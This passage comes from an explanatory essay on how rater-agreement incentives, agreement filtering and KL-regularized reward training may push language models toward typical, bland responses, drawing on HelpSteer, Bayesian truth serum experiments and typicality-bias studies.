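|---|---|---|
| Report the generic answer | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |
| Report the specific answer | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.0 |

This rater would earn more by hiding their preference under plain matching, but more by reporting it under the serum. The serum also rewards honest raters who prefer the generic answer. Suppose a rater prefers it and therefore expects a colleague to choose it with probability 0.85. They would earn 0.85 / 0.8 = 1.06 by saying so and only 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 by claiming to prefer the specific one.

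In general, a rater does best to report the answer whose probability has risen by the largest factor above its usual level. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy if the rater's own judgment raises the probability of the answer they favour by a larger factor than that of any other, and if raters' expectations before they see the task are close to the published popularity figures.

Faltings and colleagues tried a simplified version on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd; the true count was 34. The researchers told some of them, falsely, that such pictures contained 60 on average. One group could earn a four-cent bonus if their count was within one of another worker's. In the version based on the serum, a match near the current average paid one cent and a match anywhere else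 paid six. The errors below are the differences between the workers' average answer and the true count.

| Payment | Error without a hint | Error after the false hint |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for a match | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| 1 cent, plus 1 or 6 cents for a match (serum) | not tested | 0.80 |

The serum did best, though its advantage over plain matching fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Plain matching did better than one flat payment and worse than the other, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that matching made the false hint either more or less influential. The task also had a right answer, so workers who counted carefully could expect others to reach a similar number, whereas two people who think carefully about a pair of jokes may still disagree.

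Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that raters can exploit the serum by all reporting the rare answer, whatever they think. With the popularity figures above, a group that always chose the specific answer would earn 5 per comparison until the figures reflected its choices, while an honest group would average 1.25. Faltings and colleagues think such coordination is generally difficult for crowd workers, but possible when one answer is plainly the least likely. They suggest calculating popularity over a group of similar tasks and hiding it from the workers.

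A further version of the Halloween game suggests that the danger is real. Players earned $1.50 for matching on M&M's, the rarer sweet, and $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, a ratio close to the one the serum would set. Those who didn't match received 10 or 30 cents. About 46% of the groups ended up reporting M&M's every time. Paying more for the rarer answer changed which answer players converged on but didn't make them honest.

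Gao, Mao and colleagues also tried payments that depended on all the reports in a group of four. In one version, the players could earn more by having one of them dissent than by agreeing unanimously, and in the other, unanimity paid only 15 cents. Both versions largely prevented groups from settling on a single answer, but no group settled on the truth. In the first, more than half of the players used a nearly random strategy, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Faltings and colleagues also had trouble with complexity when they tested the Bayesian truth serum, an older scheme that requires workers to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. The average count was off by 7.2 even without a hint, and 28.5% of the workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payments.

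Paired comparison also makes the serum harder to apply. If a developer shuffles the responses, "left" and "right" will each win about half the time, so dividing by their popularity favors neither. The responses themselves are usually new and have no earlier votes. To use the serum against blandness, the developer would first have to sort responses into kinds, such as more and less typical, and count how often raters had preferred each kind.

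## Where agreement enters the preference data used to train language models

The ESP game and the Halloween experiment rewarded people directly for matching. Published accounts of how developers collect preference data seldom mention such rewards. They discuss agreement screening and agreement filtering much more, and the closest they come to an agreement incentive is a bonus for giving the expected answer to hidden test questions.

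Many developers publish little about their preference data. According to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Meta disclosed only that it had used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. The chipmaker Nvidia, which employs Wang, Dong and colleagues, has released several datasets with unusually full descriptions, so the evidence on filtering comes mostly from Nvidia.

### Choosing raters who agree

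In 2022, OpenAI screened candidate labelers for InstructGPT by comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text with its researchers' own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement for each. The researchers also scored answers that candidates had written to sensitive prompts, looking for about 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively.

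A cut-off of 75% is high for judgments of this kind. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that candidates had to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Even so, the candidates who passed agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened group did.

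OpenAI also gave its contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Coyne quotes its researchers as writing, "we are aligning to our preferences". If that is the aim, raters apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider, and someone who often disagrees with the developers is unsuited to the job. Coyne argues that agreement among raters is also a reasonable check when the question has a factual answer. It is inappropriate when raters are supposed to represent what the public prefers, because members of the public disagree with each other.

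In its 2022 project, Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and didn't filter them by agreement. Its researchers hoped that varied data from a crowd would be as good value as a smaller set that was checked more.

Nvidia has moved towards checking raters' work more. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in its series, about 200 raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. For *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia used about 1,000 raters supplied by Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale AI removed the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. This screens raters for agreement after they are hired, and it gives them an incentive to agree only if they know about it.

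### Discarding votes that disagree

Raters for HelpSteer2 scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Every response had at least three raters, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Nvidia then kept the three ratings closest together. If even these differed by more than two points for either response to a prompt, it dropped both responses, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all quality checks, Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the ratings they collected.

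The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first ratings to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and the removal of outlying ratings and raters, and to 0.79 after the final filter.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar procedure for direct comparisons. Raters chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale, to discourage neutral ratings. The researchers averaged the three closest votes for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because the three votes were more than two points apart, then 22% of the remainder because the average rounded to zero, removing about 30% in total. A pair with votes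 of −1, −1 and 1 would be dropped, although two of the three raters preferred the first response.

Filtering raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. But deleting disagreements is bound to increase agreement, so the rise doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The researchers filtered the data because they considered a near-zero average a low-confidence label, which might add noise to the reward model's training.

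Keeping only the three closest votes can also turn an even split into a clear preference. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, which average zero. The three closest votes are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2, so the dataset records the first response as better. The label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the second response, one of them strongly.

Nvidia used the same rule for a larger dataset with more than 40,000 samples and over 6,400 raters from 77 countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says that a wide spread of votes suggests either that raters missed something or that the task was "overly subjective". The second explanation matters more for blandness, because writing a joke or a poem is a subjective task.

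Filtering for agreement can strengthen a slight preference even if every rater votes sincerely. Suppose raters prefer the more typical of two responses 60% of the time, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which three raters all agree. If they vote independently, all three choose the typical response 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and the unusual one 6.4% of the time (0.4³). The developer discards 72% of the pairs, and the typical response wins 77% of those that remain. The reward gap between the two responses in the Bradley-Terry formula triples, from 0.41 to 1.22. Requiring n raters to be unanimous multiplies the gap by n.

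This result depends on why the votes split. In the example, raters split 60 to 40 on every pair. If everyone preferred the typical response in 60% of pairs and the unusual one in the other 40%, all the votes would be unanimous and the filter would change nothing. Nvidia's rules also don't require unanimity. Dropping a near-tie removes the majority's votes along with the minority's, so that pair no longer pushes the model toward either response.

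### Pay, hidden tests and dismissal

OpenAI's account of hiring raters for InstructGPT and Nvidia's descriptions of its data collection mention no bonus for matching another rater. That is weak evidence that nobody pays one, because vendors such as Scale AI manage many of the raters, and OpenAI and Nvidia may not know or report the pay terms.

Researchers have, however, paid raters for passing hidden tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hired people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, to compare responses. They mixed in "golden" questions with known answers and paid a bonus for answering these correctly. Their theory implies that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. The golden questions revealed more about raters' behavior than a standard attention check, which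 is an instruction to select a particular option to prove that one is reading.

Like a spot check, this bonus rewards raters for agreeing with the developer's chosen answer. If the questions really are clear-cut, this puts little pressure on raters to set aside their own taste. But Liu and colleagues used reward models to find such questions, and reward models learn from earlier preference data. To earn the bonus, a rater therefore has to agree with earlier raters, at least where their preferences were clearest.

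Reporting on data workers gives few details about what happens to people who disagree. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems of data workers in the United States. Someone who doesn't know how an employer measures quality, and who could lose work over it, has a reason to be cautious. But neither problem shows that employers punish disagreement.

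*OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. A ban on such tools may preserve some variety in their judgments, since contractors who all ask the same chatbot for a verdict would probably agree more often than those who judge for themselves.

Vendors may influence raters less directly. In HelpSteer3-Preference, votes from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while votes from another vendor's raters clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to make stronger judgments. They also suggest that the other vendor's prompts were easier, which would make the responses harder to tell apart. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference votes also came from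 Scale AI but clustered around zero, so the vendor is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Carelessness and taste

Developers have good reasons to check agreement. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for this kind of work, and was surprised by how many people tried to cheat. Random clicking also makes clear cases look contested. If 90% of attentive raters prefer response A, two of them will agree 82% of the time. If each rater instead picks at random half the time, A gets only 70% of the votes and agreement falls to 58%.

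Attentive raters whose preferences are split 70 to 30 would also agree 58% of the time, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether raters are careless or have different tastes. Asking each rater the same question twice could help tell these apart. If raters' tastes are stable, the attentive group will repeat all their answers, while the half-attentive group will repeat about 63% of theirs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose self-consistency checks. They describe monitoring by experts as the usual method, but find that it works poorly for preferences, partly because raters differ from one another. A self-consistency check doesn't penalize raters for an unusual opinion as long as they give the same answer when asked again.

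People don't always give the same rating when they judge the same thing twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this, because raters who had passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

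Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the labels stricter as well as less noisy. A quality check can therefore change what the data favour even when it doesn't measure whether raters agree with one another. But the raters judged the harmfulness of prompts, so the result doesn't show whether such a filter would favour generic responses. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

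Raters often disagree because they like different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual votes behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Leaving out cases in which raters had only slight preferences or none, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, and a disagreement can have more than one cause.

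| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One example under aesthetic taste is a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses were playful verse, and raters disagreed about which was better. A filter that treats such disagreement as noise would remove this pair, though neither response was bland. Errors, which a careful rater should catch, were a factor in at most a quarter of the disagreements.

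The best practical argument for filtering is that reward models trained on filtered data do well. Wang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each have one response marked as better. It chose correctly 89% of the time after training on HelpSteer2, 74% after training on Anthropic's less filtered data and 66% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. The datasets also differed in their prompts, in the quality of the responses and in how raters recorded their judgments, so the gaps can't be attributed to filtering alone. A high score also doesn't show that a reward model handles matters of taste well, because every RewardBench task has a response marked as better.

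### Reward models and AI judges on split votes

To see what happens to disagreement in training, Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual vote. They then measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had opposed the majority's choice, this was 79% for models trained on majority labels and 67% for those trained on all the votes. In Bradley-Terry terms, these probabilities correspond to score gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7 points. The difference was much smaller for HelpSteer2, at 75% and 72%. Even when most MultiPref raters had called a pair a tie, the probabilities were 66% with majority labels and 58% with all the votes.

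Keeping every vote made the reward models less decisive in general, but they still couldn't identify which pairs were contested. A model that could would usually show a smaller gap between the two responses' scores in a pair that sharply divided raters than in one that didn't. The Bradley-Terry models did this only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance, whichever labels they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. These identified the divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time and predicted which response people preferred about as accurately.

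Developers also use agreement to choose which AI systems act as raters, commonly by checking how often an AI judge picks the response that people preferred. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cite GPT-4's score of 86% on RewardBench as a limit on the quality of the preference data it can produce.

This kind of test favours judges that always side with the majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A in every pair. A judge that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one that randomly picks A 60% of the time, as people do, will match 52% of the time. Measured against the majority's choice, the two judges score 100% and 60%. A developer who selects the judge with the highest agreement therefore gets one that never picks the response the minority prefers.

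Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge given a widely used prompt often picked a winner even when people disagreed, though it could have declared a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

The judge had preferences of its own in contested cases, but they didn't consistently favour stock responses. When people disagreed about two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help beat one that didn't 77% of the time, while a flat statement that the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. The advice and the flat statement would fit equally many prompts. In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for those that asked the user what they meant.

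Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks so that AI judges don't penalise reasonable responses, which extends agreement filtering to evaluation. The benchmarks would be fairer to a model that asks for clarification, but they would also contain fewer of the prompts on which people's tastes differ.

None of these studies compares how varied or specific the preferred responses are with and without pressure to agree. A researcher could make this comparison for filtering without collecting new ratings, because Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind both of their datasets. The researcher could measure how typical the winning responses are when every vote counts and again after applying Nvidia's rules. Testing an incentive would require two groups of raters to judge the same pairs, one for a flat fee and the other with a bonus for matching.

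## Do raters prefer typical text?

If pressure to agree pushes raters towards typical answers, the resulting preference data should favour typical text. Finding this preference would not show that pressure to agree caused it, since raters may simply like familiar writing. But if the data showed no such preference, the second step of the argument would look doubtful.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer the more typical of two responses when their quality is equal. They call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse.

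### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues assume that raters' judgments follow this formula:

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε

Here r is the reward that raters' judgments imply for a response, and r_true is how well the response does its job. The next term measures typicality as the logarithm of π_ref, the probability a base model assigns to the response given the prompt, and α is the weight raters give to typicality. If α is positive, raters favour the more probable of two equally good responses. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when raters compare two responses to the same prompt.

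Estimating α requires pairs of responses that are equally good. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in HelpSteer, Nvidia's first dataset, which has up to four responses to each prompt and separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used correctness to stand for r_true and helpfulness for r. This gave them 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, to which they fitted

P(A is rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)))

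where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with α times ℓ in place of the score. They also fitted all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor. They did each calculation with two base models, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| | Llama 3.1 405B Base | GLM 4.5 Base |
|---|---|---|
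| Equal correctness: α | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.07 |
| Equal correctness: odds ratio | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| All pairs: α | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |
| All pairs: odds ratio | 1.80 | 1.83 |

The odds ratios apply to two responses whose typicality differs by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1.42 means the more typical response has a 59% chance of being the more helpful one. With Llama, one standard deviation in the matched pairs is about 0.62, so the average token in the more typical response is nearly twice as probable. The preference for typical responses is moderate, but far too consistent to be due to chance.

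Across the full set of pairs, α is smaller, but the odds ratios are larger because the responses differ about twice as much in typicality, which makes one standard deviation a bigger step. Pairs that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in typicality too, which hints that a base model's probabilities reflect quality as well as convention.

The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. The test can still show that α is positive, but 0.57 can't be used directly in a calculation based on whole responses.

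### Equal correctness and equal quality

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Suppose two summaries of a report about a fire are both accurate, but one is orderly and the other repeats a sentence and changes tense halfway through. A rater will probably find the orderly one more helpful, and a base model will probably assign it a higher likelihood. The regression would count the rater's preference as typicality bias, even though the rater had a good reason for it.

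HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, meaning the consistency and clarity of the writing, and its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63. To measure coherence automatically in its own model's responses, *HelpSteer* used the probability of the text under a base model. In a test, this measure distinguished original from shuffled text 98.5% of the time for Reddit posts and 99.7% for legal documents. Nvidia's researchers thus took high probability as a sign of good writing, while Zhang and colleagues took nearly the same quantity as a sign of conventional writing, and it can be a sign of both.

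HelpSteer's prompts make this problem worse. They average about 2,500 characters, five times the length of the responses, because many include a text for the model to summarise, rewrite or extract information from. A summary that stays close to its source is more probable, given the source, than one that departs from it, so typicality in these pairs may partly measure faithfulness. The data are also a poor guide to how raters judge jokes and stories, where many answers are equally good and Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to act as a tiebreaker.

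Length is another possible confounder. In HelpSteer, verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that people also tended to prefer the longer response in Anthropic's preference data. Text becomes easier to predict once a model has seen some of it, so longer responses may have a higher average probability per token. A preference for longer responses would then look like a preference for typical ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report an extreme case in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, where a one-word story, "Silence", came out as highly improbable. They fixed the problem by placing the writing prompt in front of each story before calculating its probability. Zhang and colleagues' formula also accounts for the prompt, which should remove much of the distortion, but their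 regression has no term for length.

Separating typicality from quality is hard even in an experiment designed for it. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories by the same model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. The researchers did get a difference by raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, or by picking the most and least predictable of several ordinary stories. They then read four pairs from each of these two methods without knowing which story was which. They gave a coherence score of 2 or lower out of 5 to three of the eight less predictable stories and one of the eight more predictable ones. One of the incoherent stories describes a river shown on a map that has not existed for centuries, according to the next line.

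Readers judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs. In some pairs they were rejecting a story that made no sense, which could look like typicality bias to anyone who saw only the votes and the probabilities. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose four of the pairs for their wide gaps in predictability.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement. The prompts often asked the model for clarity. Its revisions probably also made the texts more conventional, in which case raters who wanted clear prose would have ended up choosing typical prose.

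Zhang and colleagues matched pairs of HelpSteer responses only on correctness. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the four scores together account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Matching pairs on all four would be a stricter test, because it would remove much of what might be the effect of ordinary quality from the estimate of α.

Even a perfect estimate of raters' lean toward typical text would not link it to pressure to agree, because the regression does not compare raters under more and less of that pressure. HelpSteer's raters scored each response separately, and at least two human reviewers checked each rating. A rater might give safe scores to satisfy a reviewer, but Nvidia mentions no bonus for agreement.

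### Base models as predictors of preferences

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a base model gives the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They used five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. A model whose probabilities were unrelated to preferences would score 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Range across the five models |
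|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8% to 61.7% |

All 20 results are above 50%. With 2,500 pairs, though, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preference data contain a typicality bias, but this test doesn't control for quality, including correctness. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, so the preferred response is nearly always the more correct one. A base model trained on much of the web may give true statements a higher probability than false ones, which alone could produce a score of 60%.

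In HelpSteer2, length is a less likely explanation because its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.08. Coherence, which had a correlation of 0.50, is still a possible explanation.

The UltraFeedback result doesn't measure human preferences, since GPT-4 supplied the labels, and AI judges seem to favour probable text more than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared the two in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using data from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between responses from two language models. Most of the AI judges they tested favoured the response to which they assigned a higher probability, and most did so more strongly than the human users had on the same pairs. The preference was about as strong when another model had written the response. The researchers could not include GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

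Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for short stories. They asked people and an AI judge to rate 100 stories by human writers and 100 by language models, without saying who wrote which. People gave the human stories an average creativity score of 3.16 out of 5 and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI judge gave every one of the models' stories a 5 for creativity.

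Preference training may not cause AI judges' preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested two families of small open models at successive stages of training, asking each version which of two stories was better. No trained version's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point, although the data do not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. In one family, the base model already slightly preferred predictable stories.

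### Familiarity without pressure to agree

Zhang and colleagues explain typicality bias with findings from cognitive psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. People also tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to take in, an effect of processing fluency. The researchers also cite the availability heuristic, by which things that come to mind easily seem more likely, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

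None of these effects requires an incentive to agree, so if they are strong, much of the preference for typical text would remain without that incentive.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the psychological causes directly. They found that preferred responses are more probable under a base model, but that probability reflects what is common in a vast collection of text, which can differ from what a particular rater has read. Someone who rates chatbot responses all day has seen the stock phrases many times and may be sick of them.

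Studies of how raters work give the fluency explanation some indirect support. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded which words raters moved their mouse over as they compared two responses. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. This suggests that raters often decide partway through, and ease of reading can influence a quick decision more. The result is equally consistent with raters spotting a bad response early and moving on.

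Raters seldom mention style when they explain their preferences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons that HelpSteer2 raters had written. About 90% mentioned factors close to the qualities in the rating guidelines, such as helpfulness and correctness, and only 5.9% mentioned stylistic ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their instruction that raters focus on substance. They may be right, but fluency is supposed to influence people without their noticing, so a rater who liked a response because it was familiar might sincerely describe it as clear.

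### Vague responses

A response can be probable without being generic. For example, "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" is both predictable and specific. Vagueness is closer to what people mean by blandness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests vagueness directly, along with length, list formatting, jargon and flattery.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a specific response explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being, and most of this could also answer a question about sleep. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated response to undo the exaggeration, and the researchers paired the two versions so that both responses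 in a pair had been rewritten. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

Four reward models chose the vague response about 61% of the time on average, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They also chose the padded response 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the one with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21%. The models chose lists nearly 90% of the time, but so did people. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, also favoured vague responses more than people did.

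These results count against the idea that people reward generic text and models merely copy that preference. The evidence is weaker for vagueness than for the other four features. Paid participants judged those four, but three of the researchers judged the vague responses because the questions were about research on language processing and required expert knowledge. Experts who have set out to study vagueness are good at noticing it, but a contractor who doesn't know the field might mistake a broad overview for a thorough answer.

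Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection all four reward models had trained on. Lists had won 65.5% of the time when only one response was a list, and responses with jargon had won 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. A reward model could have learned to favour lists and jargon from these imbalances and then exaggerated them. Across all five features, the average correlation with the reward models' choices was +0.36, while the correlation with people's choices on the same pairs was −0.12.

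The training data explain the models' preference for vague responses less well. The correlation between vagueness and preference in the Skywork sample was about the same as in the experiment, where people chose vague responses much less often than the models did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalise them less. Formatting may also have contributed, since the reward models strongly favoured structured text. In the example they print, the vague response is a series of labelled topics, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is ordinary prose.

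Further training can reduce the preference for vague responses, whatever its source. The researchers added 1,000 training pairs in which the rejected response was a vague rewrite of the original rejected response. This lowered the rate at which the reward models chose vague responses by about 30 percentage points and hardly changed their scores on RewardBench.

### Novelty in stories and quotations

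Creative writing is the best place to look for typicality bias because it often has no correct answer that could also affect ratings. Tutone and colleagues found that people gave slightly higher ratings to more predictable stories on nearly all of the 11 qualities they scored. The strongest correlations between unpredictability and ratings were −0.23 for effectiveness, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and −0.21 for elaboration. The calculation also pools stories by people and by models, so if the models' stories were more predictable and rated slightly higher, that could produce part of the correlation. Tutone and colleagues think readers may find highly unpredictable stories disjointed, in which case the lower ratings would again reflect quality.

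Readers seem to welcome novelty when the unusual option is well made. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 judges, from middle-school students to literature specialists, compared pairs of quotations that might accompany short passages. An existing system selected one quotation mainly for its closeness in meaning to the passage, and a second system selected the other for novelty as well. The researchers had checked that both quotations fitted. In 600 decisions, the judges chose the more novel quotation 78% of the time and the other 17%, with no clear preference in the rest.

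Typicality bias predicts the opposite. The new system may have found quotations that were better in other ways, and the researchers' own scoring model determined what counted as novel. Still, quotations avoid the problem that spoiled the comparison of stories. A line someone thought worth quoting is usually coherent even when it is surprising, whereas a model that writes less predictably often writes worse. Raters of model responses may therefore choose typical text largely because the unusual alternatives are faulty.

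Ratings from Open Assistant, a dataset in which volunteers scored model responses, also suggest that people do not dislike originality as such. *HelpSteer* reports that creativity correlated with overall quality at 0.34. The correlation for humour was −0.10, so jokes may have been unwelcome in many of the conversations.

Preferences also vary with the reader's training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers chose between excerpts by expert writers and by AI models. When the models were given only a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of nearly eight to one, while the other readers chose the AI writing in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The experiment did not isolate predictability, but *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower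 Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models' creative writing is more predictable than professionals'. The trained readers were therefore probably choosing the less typical text.

The trained readers also agreed with one another far more about the quality of the writing, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08, barely above chance, among the others. A developer who hired the group with the highest internal agreement would therefore get the readers who preferred human writing. Comparing each reader with the majority of all 544 would probably lead the developer to reject those same people, because they were a small minority with different taste. Agreement screening can favour or penalise a taste for unusual writing, depending on whose judgment the developer uses as the standard.

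## How reward training turns a slight lean into a narrow output

When two responses in the HelpSteer data are equally correct but one is a standard deviation more typical, raters find the more typical one more helpful about 59% of the time. Few users would notice if a model only reproduced that proportion. But reward training adjusts the model to maximise an objective, and the model that best does so can favour typical responses far more strongly than the raters did.

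### The model that maximises the objective

The objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, one set of probabilities does better than every other:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective, which then becomes

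β log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term, because it doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that maximising the objective therefore amounts to moving the model towards π*. DPO has the same optimum. Real training usually stops short of it, so π* shows where training is heading but not exactly how the finished model behaves.

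Z(x) cancels out when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

In the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a rater prefers A. The trained model therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of raters prefer A, their odds are 1.5 to 1, so a β of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The title *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests treating the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence. In those terms, a β of 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times.

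Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling both changes nothing. A value of β is therefore meaningful only for a given scale of rewards. The examples below use the Bradley-Terry scale.

### Three equally good jokes

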